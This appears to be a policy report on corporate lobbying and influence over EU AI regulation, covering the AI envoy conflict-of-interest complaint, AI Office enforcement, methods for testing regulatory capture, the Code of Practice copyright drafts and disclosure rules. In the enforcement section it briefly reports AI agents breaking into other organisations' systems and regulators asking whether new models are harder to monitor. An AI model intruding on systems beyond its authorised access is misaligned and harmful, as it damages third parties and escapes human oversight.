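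Snabe's position at Siemens attracted the most criticism because the company had lobbied to narrow the AI Act. According to The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest*, Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. The Next Web wrote in the headline of *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* that Siemens had "helped gut" the Act. The Omnibus removed overlapping rules for machinery, which would help an industrial manufacturer, but legislators negotiated that change before Snabe became envoy, so his appointment can affect only later policy.

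The Commission said it had put "robust safeguards" in place. Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards, including those of the software company C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). This keeps him out of the companies' decisions while he advises the Commission, but it does not remove his financial interest if he keeps his shares, or the prospect of returning afterwards. The Commission said it also had safeguards for the period after his term.

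The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September. At that stage she asked the Commission to answer the campaign groups' letter, which it had ignored since June, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The groups welcomed the inquiry and called on the Commission to cancel the appointment, but the Ombudsman's request for a reply did not mean she agreed with them.

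By 12 November the European Ombudsman had opened a case on the substance of the complaint. *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (European Ombudsman, 2026) concerns the alleged conflict of interest and whether the Commission followed its rules on special advisers. These rules require the commissioner who appoints an adviser to ensure that the adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the job. On 18 November Snabe presented his plans to the AI Board, where national governments coordinate how they apply the Act. By early December the Ombudsman had not announced a conclusion, and Snabe was still in his post.

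### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). How far companies succeeded in shaping the Code therefore matters in practice, because officials can now check whether signatories do what they promised.

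On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should give it some information that the companies have not selected.

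The requests went to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the office or had not published a summary of their training data. Joining the talks seems to have spared some providers early scrutiny. That is a benefit of cooperation, but it could also lead officials to treat familiar companies more leniently.

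The first serious test came when AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. In September a Commission spokesperson said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could even recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By October the AI Office was investigating both companies, although lawyers disagreed about how far the Act covers such incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

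Uuk reports that in November the Commission sent both companies more questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It had not announced a fine or a recall by early December.

Several groups that took part in the arguments over the Code now want the AI Office to go further. Pour Demain, The Future Society and the French safety group CeSIA wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarised, urging the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about their own models, including the computing power used and the test results. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations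 itself.

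## How to test whether influence changed a rule

When a rule matches what a company wanted, the company's lobbying may have persuaded officials, but they may also have agreed with it all along, or someone else may have pushed for the same change. It can be hard to tell which happened, as with the Digital Omnibus proposal to limit people's access to their own data. Google had asked the German government for such a limit in August 2025, but Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that the government also lobbied for the Commission's change in its own position paper. The government may have been passing on Google's wishes, or it may have had other reasons, since companies of every kind have to answer requests for personal data.

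In 2013, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding standard for proving capture. A critic must first say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. The critic must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, that the industry sought this shift, and that it acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

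Wei and colleagues drew on Carpenter to define capture, and their interviews show why the first requirement is difficult to meet for AI. Experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than half of the interviews. Comparing a lobby paper with a law does not address this requirement, because it can show that the law's text moved towards industry but not that the public lost by it.

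### Measuring how far a text moved

Preference attainment is how much closer the final rule is to what a group asked for than the starting text was. Researchers place the texts and the group's ideal on a scale and subtract one distance from the other:

preference attainment = distance from starting text to ideal − distance from final text to ideal

Suppose a scale for copyright duties runs from 0 (no duty) to 10 (the strictest duty anyone has proposed), and a rule goes from 8 in the first draft to 5 in the final text.

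| Group (invented figures) | Ideal | Distance at the start | Distance at the end | Preference attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that lobbied for weaker duties | 2 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Library association that contacted nobody | 4 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Authors' group that lobbied for stricter duties | 10 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The library association did nothing to influence the rule, yet it gets the same score as the company. Every group with an ideal of 5 or less scores 3 on this scale, whether or not it campaigned. Expressing the score as a share of the starting distance makes the problem worse, because the company then scores 50% and the association 75%.

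The measure can also miss real influence. Suppose the final text would have been at 3 if the authors' group had not taken part. In that case, the group moved the rule by two points but still scored −3.

Influence is the difference between the final rule and the rule that officials would have written without the lobbying. Nobody can observe that second rule, so preference attainment uses the starting text in its place, which causes both errors. For the same reason, the measure also misses anything a company achieved before the first draft, such as keeping a duty out of it.

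Preference attainment is more useful when researchers compare many rules. They can check whether the texts move further towards a group's ideal when the group lobbies than when it does not. Even then, groups may choose to lobby on rules where they expect to get their way.

### Tracing the steps

Process tracing examines one case in detail. The researcher lists the steps by which the influence is supposed to have worked, then looks for the evidence each step should have left.

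The first step is to establish the order of events, because a request cannot cause a change that officials had already made. The open letter that Microsoft signed in November 2022 came too late to explain the Council's postponement. However, a paper's date is only the latest possible date of a request, since a lobbyist may have made the same request in conversation a month earlier.

A company can only have influenced a rule if it had access to the people who wrote it, directly or through someone else. Meeting records and invitation lists can establish that access. But large companies have access to most officials who regulate them, so they would pass this test for nearly every rule, including those that went against them.

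Shared wording can be stronger evidence if it is unusual. If a law repeats a company's odd phrase or its mistake, the drafters probably consulted the company's paper. Common legal phrases such as "reasonable efforts" are weaker evidence because two people can easily choose them independently.

Officials' own reasons are often the most informative evidence and the hardest to get. An internal note from before the lobbying may show that officials had already decided. An email forwarding a company's paper with an instruction to adopt its third paragraph would come close to proving influence. Public explanations are less reliable because few officials will admit giving in to a lobbyist.

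Finally, the researcher should look for other requests the company made at the same time that the same officials did not accept. If officials accepted only two of thirty requests, the company's general power over them is a poor explanation for why those two succeeded, and something about the two requests may explain it better.

### The phrase "reasonable efforts"

The dispute over copyright in the Code of Practice is a good case for these tests, because the drafts are public and lobbyists in Germany upload written submissions to a public register. AI companies mine text and data to train models, and EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for such mining unless the rightsholder opts out. One common way to opt out is to use a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a website that automated crawlers should not visit.

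A two-page document in the register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, criticises the Code's second draft for "unworkable third-party opt-outs" and for unclear due diligence when companies acquire datasets. It recommends that both duties "should be subject to 'reasonable efforts'". The third draft used "reasonable efforts" three times in its copyright section, so the recommendation appears to have succeeded.

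The two-page document names no author, but its register entry, Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), shows that Google Germany filed it and sent it to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025. The entry also lists five other papers on the Code, including 102 pages that Google sent to the economy ministry in January and a single page in German, *AI Act Code of Practice*, that it sent to members of the German parliament, also on 17 February.

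The third draft came out on 11 March, shortly after Google wrote to the finance ministry, so Google could have influenced it but had little time to do so. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) had scheduled the third draft for the week of 17 February. The drafters had probably done much of the rewriting by the time Google wrote, although they then took three more weeks.

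Google's request is also unlikely to have reached the drafters through the finance ministry. The ministry had no part in drafting the Code, and Google could speak to the drafters directly in the provider workshops, which began on 20 January. The German government could have passed the request on, since the drafters met representatives of national governments. But the document is better evidence of what Google wanted than of how the drafters heard about it.

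In a confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which Google sent to the digital ministry on 25 February, several model providers also called for removing the measure on opt-outs beyond robots.txt. They added that the Code should in any case require "reasonable efforts" instead of "best efforts". They also called for removing the measure on datasets from other companies, as did *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, another paper in the register, whose filer is unnamed.

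Comparing the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, with the copyright section that Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) presented in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a mixed result:

| Subject | What the companies asked for | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs beyond robots.txt | "Reasonable efforts" (Google); removal, or "reasonable efforts" (joint paper) | "Best efforts" to comply | "Best efforts" to comply |
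| Datasets from other companies | "Reasonable efforts" (Google); removal (joint paper) | Due diligence, with "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to check that the data comply with copyright law | "Reasonable efforts" to find out whether the crawlers that collected the data obeyed robots.txt |
| Lawful access to works | Removal or mere encouragement (joint paper) | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | No bypassing of paywalls and similar barriers |
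| Piracy websites | A narrower duty (joint paper) | Avoid widely known ones | "Reasonable efforts" to avoid those that European courts or authorities have recognised |
| Models that reproduce protected works | Leave the risk to companies further down the chain (joint paper) | "Best efforts" to prevent it | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |
| Contact point for rightsholders | Doubts about its value (joint paper) | Required | Required, but for a narrower set of complaints |

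The opt-out wording Google asked for did not appear. Both drafts say "best efforts", which lawyers usually treat as the more demanding standard. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* that even this is weaker than the copyright directive, which requires companies to respect opt-outs without qualification.

The phrase "reasonable efforts" was already in the second draft's provisions on datasets, two months before Google's paper. The museum network NEMO noted this at the time in *Second draft of AI Code of Practice* and described the language as nonbinding. Only the commitment to carry out due diligence when buying a dataset was unqualified. The third draft therefore did not simply replace firm duties with "reasonable efforts". The clearest change from one to the other concerned models that reproduce protected works, a subject Google's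 two pages did not mention.

Searching only for the phrase would understate what the companies gained. The second draft required a provider to seek assurances about the copyright status of a private dataset and, if these were inadequate, to examine random samples. The third required it only to try to find out whether a crawler had obeyed robots.txt.

The duty on opt-outs also became narrower, although the words "best efforts" stayed. It now covered only data that providers collected by crawling the web, which COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) calls a curious and probably unintended effect. Providers had to follow newer opt-out methods only if these came from a cross-industry standard or from talks that included AI companies. The joint paper had included the complaint that providers could not tell which standards they would have to follow.

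COMMUNIA, which defends users' rights in copyright law, also sided with the companies, though its motives were different. It asked the drafters to delete the measures on infringing output because it thought they went beyond the AI Act and could prevent legitimate uses. When the third draft weakened the main measure, COMMUNIA (2025) called this the most notable of several "significant improvements". COMMUNIA and the model providers would get equal credit for that change under a preference-attainment score, and the drafts don't show which of them the drafters listened to.

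Rightsholders pushed the other way. EANA's *Comments and suggestions on the second draft of the Code of Practice* (2025) told the drafters on behalf of news agencies that robots.txt was not enough, partly because agencies' articles appear on websites that other companies control. This pressure may be why the "best efforts" wording survived, but the drafters had their own reason for two levels of duty. According to COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the chair told participants that robots.txt was the only method used on a large scale, and so the only one that providers could promise to follow in full.

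In their opening statement to the third draft, the chairs and vice-chairs, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), wrote that they had mainly simplified and clarified the text. They said that feedback had led to "substantial changes" and counted 336 submissions on the second draft, but did not say whose feedback had changed which measure. Simplification could explain why they merged several measures, but not why a check on copyright compliance became a question about robots.txt.

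The same companies also clearly failed to get some changes they sought. The joint paper proposed deleting two measures on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the final Code still requires providers to protect their models from theft. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign, it still objected to "departures from EU copyright law", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. However, the final Code has no separate measure on datasets from other companies, so the providers eventually got the removal they had asked for in February.

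The third draft moved towards the model providers' position on most copyright points, and they had asked for much of this beforehand through channels that could reach the drafters. This makes some influence likely, but it does not show that Google's two pages caused any particular change. The phrase that first suggests a match is the weakest part of the case. The providers' written feedback from January and the copyright drafters' notes from the following weeks would be much better evidence. If the drafters wrote in those notes that they narrowed the dataset duty because of the companies' objections, the causal claim would be strong. If they had already planned the change before the workshops, the claim would lose most of its support.

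### What AI policy experts thought in 2024

When documents are missing, researchers can ask people who watched the process. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with experts in the United States. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and grantmakers. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

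| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that named it as important, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence through researchers | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about models | 9 |
| Status, or deference to industry's expertise and prestige | 7 |
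| Media capture | 7 |
| Information overload | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, the kind of capture that critics of AI safety laws usually have in mind.

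These numbers describe what experts believed companies were doing, not what the companies achieved. The interviewer showed everyone a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered, so people may have named some they would not have thought of themselves. The sample was small and not random. Gifts from supporters of RAND, the research institute where Wei was a fellow, paid for the work.

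The study is best read as an early baseline, because no American, British or EU rules on general-purpose AI were in force at the time and industry had little to capture. Later research has mostly examined the same mechanisms without settling their effect. Tran and colleagues' analysis of public comments is consistent with the low score for information overload. Birhane and colleagues' study of news stories and Karakanta and colleagues' study of the AI Action Plan are both relevant to agenda-setting, but neither shows that industry's arguments changed a rule. None of the three meets all of Carpenter's requirements.

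### Which cases get published

Campaign groups have produced much of the public evidence on AI lobbying in Europe by looking for matches between industry's requests and official texts. This method is a reasonable way to find cases worth investigating, but it is a biased measure of influence if, as in the analysis of the Digital Omnibus, nobody counts the requests that officials refused.

Suppose a trade association makes 40 requests and gets eight of them. An article that shows only those eight, each next to the matching legal text, could be accurate and still suggest that the association writes the law. A list of all 40 would show that officials refused 32. But the eight might matter more to the association's members than the other 32 combined, so a researcher should also record how important each request was to them.

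Failed lobbying is hard to study because few people have a reason to write about it. Journalists rarely report that a law stayed the same, and lobbyists have little to gain from telling clients that their work failed. Companies do complain in public while a text is still open to change, but this is weak evidence of failure because complaining is part of negotiating, however much they have already won. For example, twelve digital industry associations called the third draft of the Code "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

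The most complete form of influence, stopping officials from ever making a proposal, can be just as hard to detect because it leaves no text to compare. Outsiders sometimes learn of such influence by accident. In a court document quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, Google said it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" an EU privacy regulation. But this is only the company's own view of its work, and the regulation had other opponents, including telecoms companies and publishers.

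Lobby registers reduce this bias because they preserve requests whether or not they succeeded. A researcher can list every request in a paper, have someone who doesn't know who made them judge the outcomes, and only then count the results. Making the list before the next draft appears would be better still, but the German register was too slow for that. On 10 March 2025, the day before the third draft came out, the Lobbyregister entry showed two of Google's papers on the Code but did not yet include the request for "reasonable efforts".

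## What disclosure rules require, and safeguards that go further

Legislators wrote most disclosure rules to cover lobbyists, so a think tank that takes company money and publishes a report on AI often falls partly or wholly outside them.

| Rule | Who must disclose | What they disclose | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations that want certain kinds of access to EU institutions | Lobbying costs, or budget and sources of funding | Most donors' names, the price of each report, contact with national governments |
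| German lobby register | Organisations that lobby the federal parliament or government | Laws targeted, spending, larger donors, important written submissions | Who met whom and when |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Paid lobbyists and their employers, above set thresholds | Clients, issues and spending every quarter | Names of officials contacted, published reports, replies to consultations |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People who do political work for foreign governments, parties or companies | Contracts, payments and activities | Money from American companies |
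| US House rule on witnesses | Witnesses from outside government | Related federal and foreign-government funding, and senior roles in interested organisations | Grants from American companies and foundations |
| Journal rules | Authors | Funding for the paper and other recent ties | Reports that no journal publishes |

### The EU register

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy. According to its *Guidelines*, joining is voluntary, but only registered organisations may meet commissioners and their personal staff or speak at a parliamentary committee's public hearing. Nobody has to register to answer a Commission consultation. The Commission only recommends that respondents give a register number, which would let readers look up whatever funding information the entry contains.

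Commissioning or carrying out research to influence policy counts as lobbying under these rules. A company that pays for a study of the AI Act should therefore include the cost in its declared lobbying expenses. It declares only a total, so readers cannot see what it paid for the study. It should also list the organisations it sponsors as part of this work, but under the guidelines it does not have to give the amounts.

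A think tank normally registers as an organisation that does not represent commercial interests and declares its budget and sources of funding. Under the 2021 agreement that governs the register, it must name a contributor only if the contribution exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of its budget. CEPS caps each corporate donor at 2.5%, so it could follow this rule without naming any company, but it publishes its corporate members anyway.

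An organisation need not register to answer an official's specific request for facts or expertise, or to submit work under a contract with the Commission. CEPS's study of compliance costs therefore did not count as lobbying, which is reasonable because the Commission had ordered it. Companies could more easily stretch the exemption for requested expertise. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its 2022 paper on the AI Act, but it also used the paper to ask them to change the law.

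The register does not cover lobbying of national governments, even about EU law. Each government decides whether lobbyists must register before meeting its diplomats in Brussels, and national rules apply in the capitals. This is a serious gap for AI, because Google and Microsoft took some of their objections to the Code of Practice to national governments.

Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the European Parliament, says the register has no effective sanctions and the quality of its data depends on what organisations choose to declare. A recent case suggests the sanctions have some force. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained that MCC Brussels, a think tank linked to Hungary's former prime minister Viktor Orbán, had not disclosed its budget or funders. Four months into the investigation, MCC Brussels declared a yearly budget of €6.3 million. The register's staff later suspended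 the think tank after a dispute over how it had registered, according to The Brussels Times' *Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions*. MCC Brussels denies wrongdoing and calls the suspension an attempt to silence it.

The threat of losing access may have prompted MCC Brussels to supply the budget figure, but only after a campaign group noticed it was missing. The suspension also doesn't stop MCC Brussels from publishing research or holding conferences, and members of the European Parliament may meet unregistered groups, as Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026) points out.

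Readers can easily misuse the figures in the register. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* warns that commercial organisations declare what they spend on lobbying, while non-commercial ones declare their whole budget. A think tank with a €6 million budget can therefore look like a bigger lobbyist than a company that spends €5 million on lobbying alone. Consultancies declare their lobbying income in wide bands, the highest of which starts at €1 million. LobbyFacts, which republishes the data, instead adds up the lowest possible payment from each client, and says its totals are probably far too low. The institutions have discussed changes, and in November 2025 the EU Transparency Register website published a working group's list of measures to consider in any revision.

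### German and American rules

Germany's register is more useful for tracing arguments. Since March 2024, organisations have had to identify the laws they want to influence and upload their most important written submissions, including expert reports. For example, the register linked the unsigned *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* to Google. It does not show who attended a meeting or what they said, and uploads can come too late for opponents to respond.

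The American lobbying law covers people who contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. They report which houses of Congress and agencies they contacted, but not which officials. Lobbying contacts do not include testimony, replies to official requests for comment, or public articles and reports. A company can therefore fund a think tank's report, and the think tank can send it to an agency during a consultation, without either reporting it under this law.

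The stricter foreign-agent law requires agents to state on the material they distribute that they are acting for a foreign interest. But it does not apply when an American company funds an American think tank, and a lobbyist for a foreign company such as Mistral can usually register under the ordinary lobbying law instead.

Witnesses before House committees must declare federal grants and foreign-government payments related to the subject of the hearing. Since 2021 they must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in that subject. If none of these conditions applied, an economist would not have to disclose that their institute gets half its money from Microsoft. A RAND researcher would not have to mention funding from Open Philanthropy. The Senate has no equivalent rule covering all its committees.

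### What journals ask for

Many medical journals use a standard form on which authors disclose all funding for the paper and other relevant ties from the past three years. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has a similar rule. Such rules depend on authors' honesty and their judgment of what is relevant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers whose authors acknowledged company funding but declared no competing interests. They think most of these authors did not believe the money affected their work and were not hiding anything.

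Their other evidence is harder to interpret. Meta's research website lists more than 1,000 people who received its awards or fellowships, but a search of OpenAlex, a database of publications, found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Some recipients may have published nothing relevant, others may have published several papers, and the database misses some acknowledgements. The gap is a reason to check individual papers, but it does not show how many authors broke the rules.

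Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to audit past papers and keep a shared database of authors' interests, so that disclosure does not depend on one person's memory. They also propose retracting papers whose authors failed to disclose their interests. Retraction would deter concealment, but it could remove a sound paper over an honest mistake, which is one reason they want the database. They would also require editors and reviewers to disclose their ties.

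None of this would affect a report that a think tank publishes on its own website, where much AI policy research appears.

### How well think tanks disclose

The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, produced the largest recent rating of American think tanks. Its Think Tank Funding Tracker, launched in January 2025, scored 50 leading foreign-policy think tanks on what they publish about their donors. Nine (18%) were fully transparent, 23 (46%) were partly transparent and 18 (36%) disclosed nothing useful about their funders. The tracker concentrates on money from governments and military contractors, so it is a poor guide to funding from technology companies. In Britain, the Who Funds You? project grades think tanks from A to E, giving the top grade to those that name their larger funders and the amounts.

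These ratings measure how much an institute discloses about its funding, not how independent it is. A think tank funded entirely by Google could receive the highest score by listing every payment, while one with strong editorial rules and a hundred small donors could receive the lowest for refusing to name them. Nobody seems to have published a similar rating of AI policy institutes as a group.

Even good donor lists rarely connect the money to particular reports. A British paper, Centre Think Tank's *Following the money* (2026), does so in a few lines. It names the person who commissioned it, gives the price of £10,000, and says that Centre kept editorial control and put the contract and invoice on its website. Readers can check whether the contract gave the client a right to approve the text, which a donor list would not reveal. A think tank with a confidential contract could still publish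 the client's name, the price and who had the final say over the text.

### Five undisclosed affiliations

In September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that strong AI laws should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The proposal had 17 authors and listed only their universities and research institutes.

Casper and colleagues identified company roles for five of the proposal's authors. Joelle Pineau was a vice-president for AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl.). AI regulation could affect all of these companies. In October 2024 the proposal's authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the proposal gave their personal views. They did not name the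 people or companies involved.

None of the roles was secret, and people who follow AI research would have known most of them, but a legislator's assistant might not have. Casper and colleagues argue that knowing about the roles could have changed how such a reader judged the proposal, which is a good reason to disclose them whether or not they influenced the text.

It is harder to say whether they did. The call for strong evidence suited companies that wanted to avoid new laws. But the proposal also supported monitoring AI systems for harm after release and suggested that a register of capable models might help. Companies would have had to do some of that work. Most of the authors were not on Casper and colleagues' list. They included Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had warned that wealthy AI safety donors were distracting Congress from present harms.

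The group does not seem to have replied directly to the criticism, but its later work partly addresses it. In July 2025 the same 17 people and three new co-authors published a successor to the proposal. Its acknowledgements listed company roles for at least eight of the 20, including Li, Liang and Stoica. They also listed roles for people whom Casper and colleagues had not counted, such as Dawn Song, the founder of Oasis Labs, so the count of five for the original proposal may have been too low.

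In 2024 the group said many questions about transparency requirements needed further study. In the new 2025 version, it recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to delay action. Several authors still worked for or owned parts of AI companies, so those ties alone do not explain why the first version was more cautious.

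### Following the money behind one paper

Wei and colleagues' interview study of regulatory capture is a useful example for tracing funding, because it is an AI policy paper with a proper funding statement. A reader can look in five places to find out who paid for it.

1. **The acknowledgements.** The money came from "gifts from RAND supporters", and a RAND centre for technology and security policy carried out the work. The statement names no supporter.
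2. **RAND's annual reports.** These cover donors to the whole institute and do not match gifts to papers.
3. **Lobbying registers.** A published academic article is not a lobbying contact under American law, so the register has no entry for it.
4. **RAND's tax return.** American non-profits of this kind report their large donors to the tax authority, but can remove the names from the public copy.
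5. **Funders' own records.** Open Philanthropy published its grants, including the one it made to RAND for AI risk research nine months before the interviews began.

The grant is a plausible source of the paper's funding, but no public record connects the two, and RAND had other donors. If Open Philanthropy did fund the paper, readers might want to know that its main donor had invested in Anthropic. Nothing suggests that any donor influenced the findings.

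The last step worked only because the possible donor was a foundation that published its grants. With a trade association such as CCIA, we would have had to stop one step earlier, because its tax return lists its larger grants but not which members' fees paid for them. Intermediary funds, like the two that supported the Horizon fellowships, can hide a philanthropist's identity just as well.

### Whether disclosure works

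Disclosure is supposed to let readers discount biased advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of coins in jars they saw briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Half of the guessers whose advisers earned more for high guesses learned how the adviser was paid.

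Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than guessers who didn't know. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect people to discount what they say, or because they feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

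In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported experiments in which people trusted advisers less after they disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow their advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private. An official who reads a report alone should therefore feel less pressure than one who is briefed by its author.

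Disclosure can do more good when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that many advisers chose to avoid a conflict when they would have to disclose it, and then gave better advice. A think tank might likewise turn down a company's grant, but only if it can manage without the money.

Studies of professional readers give mixed results. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the US government had. The doctors marked down rigorous company trials as well as weak ones, so disclosure made them more sceptical but no better at telling the two apart. At the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, John and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen peer reviewers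 the authors' conflict-of-interest statements. The statements made no clear difference to the reviewers' ratings of nearly 1,500 manuscripts.

None of these experiments involved legislators or AI policy, and a coin-guessing game leaves out reputation, whereas a think tank that exaggerates may lose the trust of officials it needs to see again. Disclosure also helps people other than the immediate reader. A journalist can compare ten reports with the same sponsor, and researchers need to know which reports had company funding to test for framing bias. Disclosure serves these uses even though officials are bad at adjusting for a conflict. But the information has to be public, and the UN's AI panel, for instance, collects declarations of interest from its members without publishing them.

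Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules would be enough to limit industry's influence. One thought publishing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly, but another described American lobbying and foreign-agent laws as effective and strictly enforced.

### Pooled money and public money

The Health Effects Institute in Boston takes industry money without letting a company choose the researcher. It has studied the health effects of air pollution since 1980. About half of its core funding comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle and engine makers. One expert committee chooses the studies, and another, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit the sponsors, and it does not recommend regulations.

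The arrangement proved useful in a dispute over the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups questioned the findings and wanted the data, which included confidential medical information. The institute appointed a new team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main results. Industry could not easily dismiss this conclusion because car makers helped to fund the institute, and environmental groups would also have found it hard to dismiss the opposite result.

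Pooling funds alone does not provide this protection. American tobacco companies set up a joint research body in 1954, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. No public body helped fund it or took part in its decisions. It had a board of scientific advisers, but company lawyers selected some of the projects outside the normal scientific review.

The nearest equivalent in AI is the AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced in October 2023. It pools money from competitors, but no government partner pays half. It mainly supports technical research, whereas much of the dispute over AI rules is about costs, legal duties and who should bear them.

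An AI version of the Health Effects Institute would have a harder job. Anyone with the right equipment can measure exhaust, but studying how a model behaves across millions of conversations requires the provider's records. A study could also take longer than the model stays in use. And either funder could stop paying, so the institute would need several years of funding in advance to publish unwelcome results safely.

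Public funding lets researchers avoid company sponsors altogether. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's $43.8 billion research and development budget for 2024 with the $267 million that the US government spent on grants for misinformation research over four years. The comparison exaggerates the gap in relevant research, because most of Meta's budget pays for building products. But they are right that even a small part of that budget would exceed the funding independent researchers have. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff for governments and independent funding for universities, think tanks and the firms that audit AI systems.

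Governments have agendas too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the US government has been cutting or ending funding for research on social media and especially misinformation. Public funding can also reinforce company influence, since a researcher with a long list of company-funded papers looks like a strong applicant for public grants.

Researchers need data as well as money. Social Science One, a programme for sharing Facebook data, took almost two years to deliver it. Several papers had appeared before researchers discovered that the dataset left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nobody has shown that the omission was deliberate, but outsiders had no other data to check the dataset against. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers some access to data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest secure rooms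 where researchers can analyse sensitive data without taking copies, with an independent board deciding who gets in. They also suggest making companies publish internal research after a set time. They acknowledge that this might lead companies to do less research, so they propose a weaker rule requiring companies to disclose which experiments they ran.

### Records, contractors and limits on contact

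Since a bribery scandal in 2022, members of the European Parliament and their assistants have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Transparency International EU used such records to show that access is concentrated, with 500 organisations accounting for 47% of meetings in the current term. Only 16% of the meetings involved non-governmental organisations. Of the 100 organisations with the most access to the Commission, 84 represent corporate interests.

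A list of meetings does not show what anyone asked for. With each draft, officials could publish the written material they received and explain which requests they accepted and why. For the Code of Practice, this would have meant publishing the feedback forms and the minutes of the workshops for model providers. Companies could keep trade secrets out of the public version. Some lobbying would probably move to phone calls, but drafters who had to give a reason for each change would find it harder to rely on undisclosed conversations.

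Records that begin with the published proposal leave out the period before officials write the first draft. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought this period may be the most important, because the draft settles how everyone else sees the problem.

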